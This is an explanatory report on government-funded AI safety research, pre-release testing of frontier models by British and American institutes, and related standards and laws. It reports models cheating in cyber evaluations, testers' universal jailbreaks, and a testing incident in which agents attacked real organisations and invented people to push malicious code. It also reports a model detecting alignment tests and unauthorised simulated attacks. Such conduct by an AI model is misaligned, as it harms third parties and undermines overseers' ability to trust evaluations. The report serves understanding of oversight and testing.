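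### The persuasion study

AISI's largest experiment on people appeared in the journal *Science* in December 2025. Between them, over 76,000 participants in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models, and reported their views before and after. The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions, and whether the model had information about the participant.

Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual had little effect. The most persuasive models filled their answers with facts and figures, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Extra training could make a small open-weight model as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, so safeguards on the largest models would not stop a determined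 campaigner.

With this many participants, the researchers could separate these influences, which they could not have done with a few hundred people. Recruiting that many did not strictly require a government. At a guess of £3 per person, the participants would have cost about £230,000, which a large charity could pay, and OpenAI could find 76,000 people among its own users in minutes. But a company has little reason to publish instructions for making its product more manipulative, and even less to compare its product openly with its rivals', whereas AISI could do both.

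In September 2025, two months after the researchers released a draft of the study, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers covered by its safety framework. The timing is only weak evidence that AISI's work prompted the change, because DeepMind had published its own research on persuasive AI in 2024. OpenAI, by contrast, had removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its framework in April and said it would address the problem through its usage rules. The study gave OpenAI a reason to reconsider, since it found that a developer's training choices strongly affect how persuasive a model is. AISI's partnership with Google DeepMind includes research on a closely related subject, how AI affects people's emotions and relationships.

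### The International AI Safety Report

Governments also pay to have existing research summarised. At the first AI safety summit, in Britain in November 2023, they commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. AISI coordinates the work, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, chairs it. Independent researchers write the chapters from published evidence on what AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can reduce them. About 30 countries and several international bodies nominate a panel that comments on the drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide the content. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

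The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations by design, which makes it easier for rival governments to take part but harder to tell whether anyone has acted on it. Other advisers have made the clearest use of it. In April 2025, researchers from universities, governments and frontier companies met in Singapore and based a shared list of research priorities on it. An expert group advising California's governor cited it a few months before the state passed a law on frontier AI. Both uses are only indirectly connected to developers' decisions about training or release, and the legislators had plenty of other advice.

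Political support has also weakened. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, backed the first edition but declined to back the second. Companies can still read the report, but their safety teams wrote some of the research it summarises, so they probably learn less from it than ministers do.

### Access and independence

Many people inside frontier companies would argue that the most useful safety research needs frontier models, which only the companies have. An outsider can propose a training method that makes models more honest, but only the developer can try it on its next model. An outsider may spend a year on a problem that the company's unreleased model no longer has. ARIA's experience supports this argument. Dalrymple's team had to change course because commercial models improved faster than it had planned for.

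The poisoning study shows that some important work needs much less. Training one of its largest models, with 13 billion parameters and about 260 billion tokens, takes roughly:

6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10²² operations

The factor of six is a standard approximation for the number of operations per parameter per token. Isambard-AI could do this in under three hours. The persuasion study also relied mostly on models that anyone could use, and much of the theoretical work on alignment doesn't require a frontier model.

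Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, made the case for outside research when the company joined the Alignment Project, saying that the hardest problems need "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". Independence also protects research when a company's leaders change their minds. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. It disbanded the team within a year, after both of the team's leaders had left. The Future of Life Institute finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models become too dangerous.

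Public funders change their minds too. NSF closed its programme, AISI dropped its second round and ARIA rewrote its plan within two years. Public funders can still pay for work that companies would rarely fund, such as comparisons between competitors, published attacks on a company's own safeguards, or mathematical work that may take a decade to become useful. But they depend on companies for some of the models and money, as NAIRR does for computing time.

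The US government is now trying to give universities better access to frontier-scale computing power and models through AI Forge, a joint programme of DARPA, NSF and CAISI. The programme will fund university research on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) argues that companies neglect some of these problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial payoff. Eight frontier companies helped choose the topics at a workshop in January 2026. This should make them more willing to use the results, but they are also less likely to have picked topics that could embarrass them.

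*Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* says that the organisers have asked universities what research they could lead, and that the answers will inform a call for short proposals ending in a first "Pitch Day". The programme's portal, run by GovSignals, has listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. The programme's main purpose is military, and a method for keeping an AI system under control on a battlefield may not suit a public chatbot. But many of the research questions are the same, and a university team with access to a frontier model could test a safeguard on the kind of system it is meant for.

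## Government testing of frontier models before release

AI Forge is meant to give universities access to frontier models on terms that ordinary customers don't get. British and American government testers already have such access. In pre-deployment testing, an outside body examines a model before its developer releases it. By then the developer has done most of the training, but it can still strengthen safeguards, restrict access or postpone the launch.

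### The British and American testers

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched AISI at the November 2023 safety summit, where leading developers agreed in principle to let governments test their models. The institute grew out of a taskforce led by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, and its staff had begun pre-deployment tests by February 2024. AISI is a directorate of DSIT, so it answers to a minister. It has put its funding at about £66 million a year, an amount OpenAI spent on its operations about every nine hours in the third quarter of 2026. But Bloomberg considers AISI the best-funded state-backed AI organisation in the world, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

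CAISI belongs to NIST, the American government's standards laboratory, and is much smaller. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. That year it signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and NIST said the institute would give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. CAISI kept testing after the Trump administration took over, although observers expected it to turn from safety to speeding up American AI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that by May 2026 CAISI had added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and had renegotiated the two older ones. Its management has been less steady, and one director, Collin Burns, reportedly lost the job after four days.

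A month later, Donald Trump signed an executive order asking developers to show the government new models 30 days before general release. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, instead describes the period as up to 30 days before a developer shares a model with other trusted partners. The order divided the testing among several bodies, including the National Security Agency, instead of giving CAISI the main role. Days later, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, so any ban either had exceptions or did not last.

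### From a voluntary agreement to a published report

Testing starts with a voluntary agreement, usually a memorandum that covers what the government may examine and what it must keep secret.

The developer then gives the testers early access. An ordinary customer's account would be of limited use, because a model that refuses a dangerous question may still be able to answer it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what AISI received that year: versions of its models without some of their guardrails, prototypes of new safeguards, internal policies on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations.

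Testers usually measure dangerous capabilities with the safeguards off. In biology and chemistry they can set problems that a specialist would find hard. In cybersecurity they also let the model attack a cyber range, a simulated company network. The results depend heavily on how testers run the tests. AISI found that models do better with more computing power, so a tester who gives a model too little may underestimate it. AISI also found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which can make them look more capable than they are. For both reasons, its staff read records of what a model did as well as its score.

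The testers try to get round the model's safeguards. They worry most about universal jailbreaks, techniques that make a model help with a wide range of harmful requests instead of just one. They report their findings privately because a public description could help criminals. The developer then changes its safeguards, and the testers try again.

Government testers publish their results after a model's release, if at all. AISI and its American counterpart published their first joint results, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024, four weeks after the model went on sale. Their results on OpenAI's o1 appeared 13 days after its full release. The reports covered what the models could do, but not whether the developers had changed anything because of the tests.

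### Faults that OpenAI and Anthropic fixed

In September 2025 both companies described what they had changed. OpenAI's account covers GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a web browser and other software for its user. AISI began attacking the products' safeguards against biological misuse in May, and the two teams met about once a week until both products had launched, in July and August. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed its product configurations, fixed its policy enforcement, and further trained some of its classifiers (AI filters that detect harmful requests and answers).

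OpenAI adds that AISI considered the full system much stronger by the end. Testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings, so the company would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one.

CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with a way of manipulating the agent could have taken over the user's session and impersonated that person on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI had seen the product early but seems to have found these flaws after its release.

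Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of several versions of its classifiers, including those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Most findings led to patches or better detection. One universal jailbreak exposed a more general weakness, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of only blocking that attack. This change is closer to behavioural additionality than any single patch, because later models can use the new structure.

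Four organisations announced these results, but the evidence comes only from the two companies. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and a similar notice from NIST both refer readers to the companies' blogs for details. The companies had an interest in pleasing governments, but their accounts are still fairly convincing because the companies admit specific faults in products that were on sale, and because the fixes closely followed the testers' reports.

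The amount of danger the fixes removed is harder to judge. OpenAI points out that AISI worked with information and tools that no outside attacker would have, and with the company's account-banning system turned off. This let AISI find some failures that criminals would have struggled to find. Fixing those failures mainly protects against attackers becoming more skilled or the information leaking.

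AISI's wider results are consistent with stronger safeguards. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, summarised two years of tests on more than 30 models. AISI's experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but finding them was getting harder. They needed about ten minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours for another released six months later. AISI did not name the models, and the developers had also worked extensively on safeguards themselves in the meantime, so the improvement can't be credited to government testing alone.

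### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

Testers can also check how a developer classifies its own model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and rated its cyber abilities "Critical", the highest level in the company's safety framework. Under the April 2025 version of that framework, a model rated "High" needs strong safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. A company therefore has a commercial reason to prefer the lower rating.

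On 1 December AISI published evidence that supports OpenAI's choice. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a cyber range that AISI developed in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency. Zero Energy has stronger security than AISI's earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's two Astra models broke in without human help on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. No model had beaten "The Last Ones", an easier range that simulates a small and weakly defended company, until April.

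GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Twelve is a small number, but it is enough to rule out much luck. If the model's true success rate were 78%, it would win 12 times in a row only about one time in 20:

0.78¹² ≈ 0.05

The true rate on this range is therefore probably higher. But AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards off and no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. The result doesn't mean that a paying customer could do the same to a well-run company.

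OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra three months before AISI published its results, and had released both models by the time of publication. AISI would have had leverage if OpenAI had chosen "High" and the results had made it reconsider. Instead, the publication was probably more useful to defenders. Constantin reports that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

### Two releases that Washington changed

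There seems to be no public case of a developer postponing a launch because AISI or CAISI found a fault, but the American government changed two releases in June 2026.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a few trusted organisations on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Three days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch both off for everyone. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get round Fable's safeguards and make it identify weaknesses in software.

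Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that AISI, the US government, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours testing those safeguards before launch, and that none found a universal jailbreak. It also argues that the Amazon method revealed nothing that other companies' public models couldn't find. The Center for AI Safety counters that Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous for general release without safeguards, so the government had grounds for concern if people could bypass them easily.

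Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers considered both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline.

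Anthropic went almost three weeks without sales of its best public model and ended up with a safeguard that annoyed its customers. The studies of earlier missions recorded no such consequences. Anthropic also promised to give designated government partners expanded access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security before releasing them broadly, and to provide staff and computing power for the partners' tests. If it keeps those promises, the dispute will have permanently changed how it releases models.

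Very little of this came from publicly funded testing, however. A private company found the bypass, the government acted through export law, and CAISI checked the repair. That check may have made it easier for officials to end the ban, since they would otherwise have had to rely on Anthropic's word or Amazon's. If Anthropic was right about the weaker models, though, the ban made the public only slightly safer.

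Two weeks after the ban began, White House officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time Washington had asked an American company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) puts the number of partners at about 20. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and had expected to stagger the launch, but not with limits this strict.

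The government almost certainly caused this delay. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff this was not the company's preferred approach, and OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not become the "long-term default". The release was delayed because testing was unfinished; officials had not found a particular fault. They thought GPT-5.6 was about as capable as Mythos, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted every relevant part of government to test and approve it first.

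The request was voluntary in name. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that the voluntary process in Trump's order did not exist yet, and that OpenAI simply sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it. After what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to agree. By August, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the companies also needed government approval for the partners who get early access to their most sensitive models. The White House called participation voluntary, but people familiar with the arrangement told CNBC it was not.

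The planned review would cover only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Leaving out open-weight models is a large gap, because developers cannot recall them after release.

### An accident during testing

The government test most likely to have affected training is one that went wrong. On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AI agents were supposed to be solving a security exercise in a simulated network, but some had started acting against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 such runs out of 122. Nine of the 10 were runs of Mythos 5, about a fifth of its 43 runs.

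AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards and deliberately connected the agents to the internet. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the maintainer refused and investigators found no real-world harm.

Anthropic paused some of its external cyber tests and tightened security and monitoring for others. It also ran simulations to see how often its models would do serious harm in such situations. According to Ticong, Mythos 5 did so in roughly 80% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in roughly 30%.

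The timing makes it doubtful that AISI's work led to that improvement. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 about a month after AISI published its report, and had probably finished most of the training before the report came out. Anthropic also had reason enough to work on the problem after three incidents of its own, disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. AISI's findings may have more influence on later models, since Anthropic studied AISI's records in detail for *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

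The accident also shows that government testing carries risks. AISI normally connected agents to the internet in cyber tests, but has since stopped. A tester that examines dangerous models with their safeguards off needs security at least as good as the developer's.

### The dispute over access in autumn 2026

Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in early September without giving it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute before a release. Only selected American organisations got the model. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic, but people in AISI and elsewhere in government privately worried about the decision. AISI did test GPT-6 Astra that week.

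On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which wanted to be sure that American systems were secure before foreign partners got access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes the request as AISI's second blow in a month.

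A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so if the official was right, the government either had not applied the policy consistently or had sometimes finished its own tests in time. Ticong notes that AISI had also been able to test Mythos 5, although that model too went only to a restricted group of American organisations.

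The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request. Reuters could not get a comment from Trump's representatives or either company, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). But AISI did regain access. It tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released the model in November, and found that the model considered whether it was in an alignment test in 96% of cases. This is useful to developers because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would with real users.

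AISI could do little while the dispute lasted. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without it and faced only some bad publicity. There is no public evidence that British pressure restored the access, although ministers may have lobbied in private. AISI needs the consent of the companies and, in practice, of the American government. The American request was not a legal order either, but everyone involved remembered what Washington had done to Anthropic in June.

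The dispute did not stop AISI from criticising companies it depended on for access. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. AISI can lose access at any time, which gives it some reason to avoid embarrassing developers. The report is therefore a good sign of its independence, though outsiders can't tell what it decides not to publish.

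### Britain's plans for compulsory testing

In its 2024 election manifesto, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would turn the voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make AISI more independent of ministers. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that the government had delayed its AI bill because it wanted to align with the Trump administration. Ministers later said they would prepare a broader AI bill instead.

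In September 2026 AISI was still a directorate of DSIT, and testing was still voluntary. That month the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain. Its purpose was not to change AISI's status or make testing compulsory, and bills from individual MPs seldom become law without government support.

A law requiring developers to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain would have helped AISI in only part of the autumn dispute. It would have covered a widely available model such as Opus 5.5, but not Mythos 5.1, which was not for sale in Britain. Developers could also respond to such a law by launching later in Britain than elsewhere. If American officials told a California-based company to withhold a model and British law required it to hand the model over, the company would probably obey the Americans.

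### What a state tester adds

Without AISI and CAISI, other people would still look for faults in frontier models. The bypass that mattered most in 2026, for example, came from Amazon. Anthropic lists METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, as an outside evaluator alongside the two government bodies. METR's findings on Mythos 5.2 appear in that model's system card (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*), and Anthropic also planned to have METR independently review Anthropic's security incidents. Companies pay outside researchers to report flaws, and their own staff test constantly. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cyber safeguards.

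Some faults found by government testers would therefore have come to light anyway, though perhaps later, or after a criminal had found them. OpenAI says that other campaigns to test its biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours, yet AISI still found over a dozen problems. This suggests that AISI found at least a few that the others had missed, though the tests overlapped and the others might have caught some of them later. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent meant that flaws were reported sooner than they would have been otherwise, possibly by months, because combining them required expertise in both conventional hacking and AI.

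A government's clearest advantage in testing models is its secret knowledge. Nuclear weapons are the best example, because a company's staff cannot easily check whether its model reveals classified information when they aren't allowed to know what is classified. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, began testing Claude in 2024. It then worked with Anthropic on a classifier that separates worrying questions about nuclear technology from innocent ones, which Anthropic had started using by August 2025. No private tester could lawfully have supplied this knowledge. The advantage is smaller in cybersecurity, since many of the best specialists work for companies, but agencies such as the NCSC know things about hostile states that those specialists do not.

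State institutes are less distinctive in their independence. METR's policy is not to take payment from developers for its evaluations, and it can publish criticism too. But a state institute doesn't have to win donations or customers, and it can take the time to make slow comparisons across the industry. In July 2026 AISI reported that recent open-weight models had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Developers have more reason to trust such a comparison than one from a competitor, as was the case with DARPA's speech recognition tests.

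Neither private evaluators nor AISI can stop a launch. The American government can, at least temporarily, but it has linked that power only loosely to its testers' findings. Anthropic said in June that it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Under such a process, a finding from CAISI could delay a model or clear it for release, and developers would have a stronger reason to fix faults before testing.

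## Standards, shared tools and the route into law

Anthropic's proposal would give a government test legal consequences. Most government tests and guidance have none, but some acquire them in stages. A public body defines a term or develops a test, and companies and other testers adopt it because it is convenient. Later, a standards body or legislature refers to it, and developers have to comply.

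In October 2023, Joe Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Less than two years later, in September 2025, California used the same threshold to define a frontier model in SB 53, its law on frontier AI. Training Grok 4 took about five times that many operations.

Separating expertise from legal force helps show what a public programme contributed. Federal officials chose the threshold, but Californian legislators gave it legal force for companies after the federal order was no longer in effect. Prabhakar and colleagues record legal force separately when they compare national policies, because a detailed recommendation and an enforceable duty can cover the same conduct. If a law requires developers to run a publicly funded test, the programme deserves credit for the test, but the legislature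 deserves credit for making it mandatory.

### NIST's framework and CAISI's guidance

Congress told NIST in 2020 to write guidance on managing the risks of AI. The resulting *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary and covers every kind of AI, from software that screens job applicants to chatbots. It divides risk management into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (work out how a system could cause harm), measure (test for those harms) and manage (decide what to do about them). NIST consulted companies and others through a request for information, three workshops and two public drafts. In 2024 it added a supplement on generative AI with more than 200 suggested actions.

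Microsoft arranged its 2024 report on responsible AI under the four functions of NIST's framework, and Google did much the same in early 2025, so two frontier developers have adopted NIST's vocabulary. It is much less clear whether the framework changed their decisions, since a company can put its existing practices under new headings, and the framework sets no score that a model must reach before release.

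State legislators have given NIST's advice some legal weight. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company has a defence against certain claims if it substantially complied with NIST's generative AI supplement or a similar framework. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI included a comparable defence, but legislators postponed the law before it took effect. These laws encourage companies to follow NIST's guidance but do not require it. They deal mainly with harms such as discrimination and manipulation, so they give a developer little reason to test whether its model can break into a computer network.

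The framework is also open to political revision. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, and NIST says a new version is in progress. These subjects aren't closely related to the risks that CAISI tests for, so removing them should have little effect on frontier development. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists another task from the plan, writing technical standards for high-security AI data centres, which could matter more to developers.

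CAISI's own guidance is closer to frontier development. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a January 2025 draft for developers, has appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse. It cited Biden's order as part of its legal basis, days before Trump revoked the order. A year later CAISI published draft guidance on how to choose, run and report automated benchmarks. This draft reflects CAISI's experience of evaluating frontier models with leading American AI organisations, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, so developers had influenced the guidance before anyone asked them to follow it.

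Nobody seems to publish a list of companies that use these documents. The General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, is one definite user of CAISI's expertise. NIST lists an agreement with it to support the evaluation of AI during procurement.

In September 2026 Trump officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence" (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026), and CAISI's name changed to match. Its web page (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*) describes the centre as industry's primary point of contact in the US government. Its tasks include helping companies develop voluntary standards and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This remit allows its staff to make tests more reliable but not compulsory.

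### Inspect, AISI's testing software

In May 2024, just before an international summit in Seoul, the AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect, a free software library for testing AI models. The institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) presents Inspect as a way for governments, companies, universities and non-profits to coordinate.

A tester supplies Inspect with a set of tasks, instructions for how the model should attempt them, and a method of scoring the answers. The software runs the tasks, gives the model any tools it needs (such as a command line inside a sealed-off computer), and records every step. Because the parts are separate, the tester can repeat an experiment on another company's model by changing one setting. Laboratories can also exchange tests without rewriting them.

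*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. METR and Apollo Research, which both examine frontier models, adopted it instead of developing their own equivalents. This is good evidence that the software is useful, since both had working systems and nobody required them to switch.

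Developers have adopted Inspect too. Google DeepMind has published some of its tests for dangerous capabilities in a form that runs on Inspect. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool built on Inspect that uses one AI model to try to elicit misbehaviour from another. Anthropic and AISI had both used early versions of Petri to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5. Publicly funded software therefore supports testing at at least one frontier developer, which counts as behavioural additionality if it lasts.

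The change looks smaller when compared with what might have happened without Inspect. Anthropic's engineers could have written similar software in a few months, and a private group might well have released an alternative. AISI probably saved some engineering time and made results easier to compare, as DARPA's shared tests did for speech recognition. Inspect also standardises only how people run tests, so a company that uses it still decides which results are bad enough to delay a launch.

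Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the government to build on this success. They suggest that Inspect could become the industry standard, and that Britain's accreditation service could certify firms that test AI for critical infrastructure. They propose this partly because AISI can no longer count on early access to models. Software that outside evaluators already use would keep some of its value if developers stopped cooperating. But the proposals would require a wider mandate for AISI, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overloading its technical staff.

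### The network of institutes

AISI also planned to spread its methods through a network of similar institutes. Its 2024 progress report proposed that they share work on tests and standards and make it simpler for companies to deal with several governments. At the Seoul summit, governments agreed to set up the network, and representatives of nine countries and the EU met in San Francisco that November. For the network's first joint exercise, British, American and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1, partly to learn how small differences in method affected the scores.

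Such work may eventually spare developers from running a slightly different test for each country. So far the network has no authority over companies, and its members do not have equal access to them. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops the word "safety" and describes their shared work more precisely.

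### European standards and the code of practice

The EU instead started with a law that needed technical detail. Its AI Act sets broad duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks, and leaves much of the explanation to two kinds of document.

A harmonised standard is a technical document that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The first AI standards, which cover high-risk uses such as hiring and medical care, are late. Prabhakar and colleagues note that the EU has since revised the schedule for several high-risk obligations. Companies have considerable influence over this work. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found in January 2025 that 55% of the responsible committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies.

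The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, is more relevant to frontier developers. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they have met their duties under the Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. Developers that sign it must assess four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and report to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market.

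Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the code after hearing from nearly a thousand participants, and several of them came out of public programmes:

- Yoshua Bengio, who led the group on technical safeguards, founded Mila and holds one of Canada's AI chairs.
- Matthias Samwald, who led the work on assessing risks, teaches at the Medical University of Vienna, a public university.
- Nitarshan Rajkumar, a vice-chair, was the only AI researcher in Britain's technology department in June 2023, according to AISI's progress report, and helped to set up AISI.
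- Alexander Zacherl, another vice-chair, had worked at AISI.

The careers of these four show that when a government pays for an adviser or a testing team, it also trains people who can later write rules, in this case for a different government. Counts of papers and graduates don't measure this effect of public funding. Some of the four, especially Bengio, would have been qualified anyway, but few people outside the companies had Rajkumar's or Zacherl's experience of a state testing body.

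Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was among the first to sign. Companies that have not signed the code still have to obey the Act but must prove their compliance in other ways. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

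Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework two months after the code had listed that risk, which makes the code a better explanation for the decision than AISI's persuasion study. More strikingly, OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework a few months before it signed the code, and by signing it accepted a duty to assess a closely related risk. Research such as AISI's may have helped the case for including manipulation, but the Act gave OpenAI a much stronger reason to reverse its decision than a scientific paper alone.

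### Canada's C$8.6 million

Canada set aside C$8.6 million for AI standards in the second phase of PCAIS, about 2% of the total. According to ISED, the money went to the Standards Council of Canada between 2021 and 2026 for two streams. The AI Standardization Collaborative brings people together to work on standards, and the other stream is for conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks that an organisation meets a standard.

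ISED's evaluators left the standards pillar out of their review because the council is a Crown corporation, a state-owned body that operates at arm's length from ministers. That may be administratively correct, but nobody has publicly measured what the money achieved. The gap is awkward because standards were the part of the strategy that could most directly influence how foreign companies behave, and because the evaluators did examine other arm's-length programmes, including CIFAR's.

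Measuring the effect would not be very hard, and would cost a small part of C$8.6 million. In December 2023 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Anthropic was certified under it in January 2025, and other large developers have also been certified. An evaluator could count the Canadian proposals that made it into standards like this one, then ask the certified companies what they had to change. They might have had to change very little, since a management standard deals with procedures and doesn't limit what a model can do.

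### From Seoul to Sacramento

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the developer would keep them below it. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not do so. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu, and four more companies joined later.

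Among the large developers, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had such a framework before the summit, and Google DeepMind had published its first version just four days earlier. In February 2025, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs and xAI released a draft. The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. The deadline almost certainly caused some of these four companies to publish earlier, and perhaps to publish at all.

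The idea began outside government, though. METR had promoted it in 2023, and Anthropic was the first developer to adopt it. British officials then asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the first summit, and the Seoul commitments created an expectation that many companies would do what only a few had been doing. As part of those commitments, the companies agreed to consider outside evaluations, including by governments. AISI made this easier because it already had more than 30 technical researchers and had tested a model before its release.

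California's SB 53 made a version of that promise law 16 months after the Seoul summit. Large developers of frontier models must publish a safety framework, explain how they use national and international standards in it, and follow it. They must also report serious incidents to the state and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. The fine for a violation can reach $1 million. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $1 million every 13 minutes, so the embarrassment of a court case may deter it more than the fine.

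*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by a group under Scott Singer, explains the reasoning behind the law. Companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. The report adds that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also finds signs of a consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish such frameworks.

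SB 53 is weaker on checking companies' claims. It requires a company to disclose outside testing but not to arrange any. Ziosi and colleagues say California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI. A state official who wants to know whether a framework's claims about biological risk are true would probably have to rely on CAISI, AISI or a private evaluator, none of which works for California.

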